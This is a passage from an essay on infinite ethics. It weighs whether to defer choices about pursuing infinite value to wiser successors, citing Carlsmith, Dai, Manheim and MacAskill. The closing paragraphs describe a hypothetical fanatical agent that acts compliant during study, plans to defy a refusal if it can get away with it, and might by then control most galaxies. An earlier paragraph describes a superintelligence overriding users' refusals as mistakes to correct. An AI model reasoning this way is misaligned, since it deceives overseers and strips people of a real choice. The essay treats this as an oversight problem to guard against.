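Each of these limits depends on a number, such as a cap or a weight, that nobody knows how to justify. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith would leave the decision to a wiser and more technologically mature civilization. He thinks an adequate theory is more than "a few papers away" because it would require the relevant mathematics, physics and cosmology, and probably concepts that present-day humans can't grasp. Tarsney and Wilkinson also consider the problems unresolved for physical scenarios in which our actions predictably have infinite effects.

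Dai's version in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* gives AI a larger role. A superintelligence would start looking for larger universes only after working out that this was advisable, and Dai wants it to correct its users' philosophical mistakes, not merely defer to them. This would help people who are wrong about infinite value, but it would also make it harder for people to say no, because a fanatical agent would describe their refusal as a mistake it should correct.

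Manheim, who helped write the paper on a ceiling on value, thinks the subject already gets too much attention. He argues in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that people notice ideas because they are plausible or because they are interesting, so an exciting idea needs stronger evidence than a dull one. He doesn't think a non-zero chance that current physics is wrong is enough. Carlsmith replies that infinities also matter because of acausal influence, which doesn't require new physics. A civilization that deliberated for a million years would have time to study the question even if Manheim is right, but his warning would still apply to the most fascinating answers it found.

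Postponing the decision doesn't guarantee that the finite lives are safe. Carlsmith doubts that wise successors would decide to ignore infinities, and can imagine them being horrified at how casually we treat the subject, but he doesn't think this means they would be fanatical. If there were a 10% chance that they would approve full diversion, the expected loss would be 10^39 lives. For those who put infinite value first, the drawback is the 90% chance of refusal, though further study might make the scheme much more likely to work if it were approved. Neither side can count on successors who share its values, an expectation MacAskill compares to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

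MacAskill suggests aiming for a society that can guide itself toward a near-best future without settling now what that future is. Such a society would keep many options open, let many moral views flourish, and make major decisions through careful reflection. Diverting every galaxy to long shots at infinite value would close off nearly all of those options, and permanently banning research into infinite value would close off some too.

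The strongest objection is that a committed maximizer has no reason to accept the successors' decision. An infinite fanatic, Carlsmith's term for an agent that values finite things only for the sake of infinite ones, would support deliberation as long as it improved the odds. Suppose it expects study to make its scheme 100 times more likely to work, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the successors will then approve it. Waiting for their decision and accepting it gives the scheme five times its present chance of success. But if the agent also thinks it has a 50% chance of getting away with defying them, its best plan is to wait, ask, and act alone if they refuse.

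During the study, this agent would behave exactly like one that meant to respect the answer. The difference would appear only if people said no, and by then the agent might control most of the galaxies. An overseer who wants successors to have a real choice therefore has to keep the agent from controlling those galaxies during the study, or build an agent that would accept a refusal even when it was sure people were wrong.
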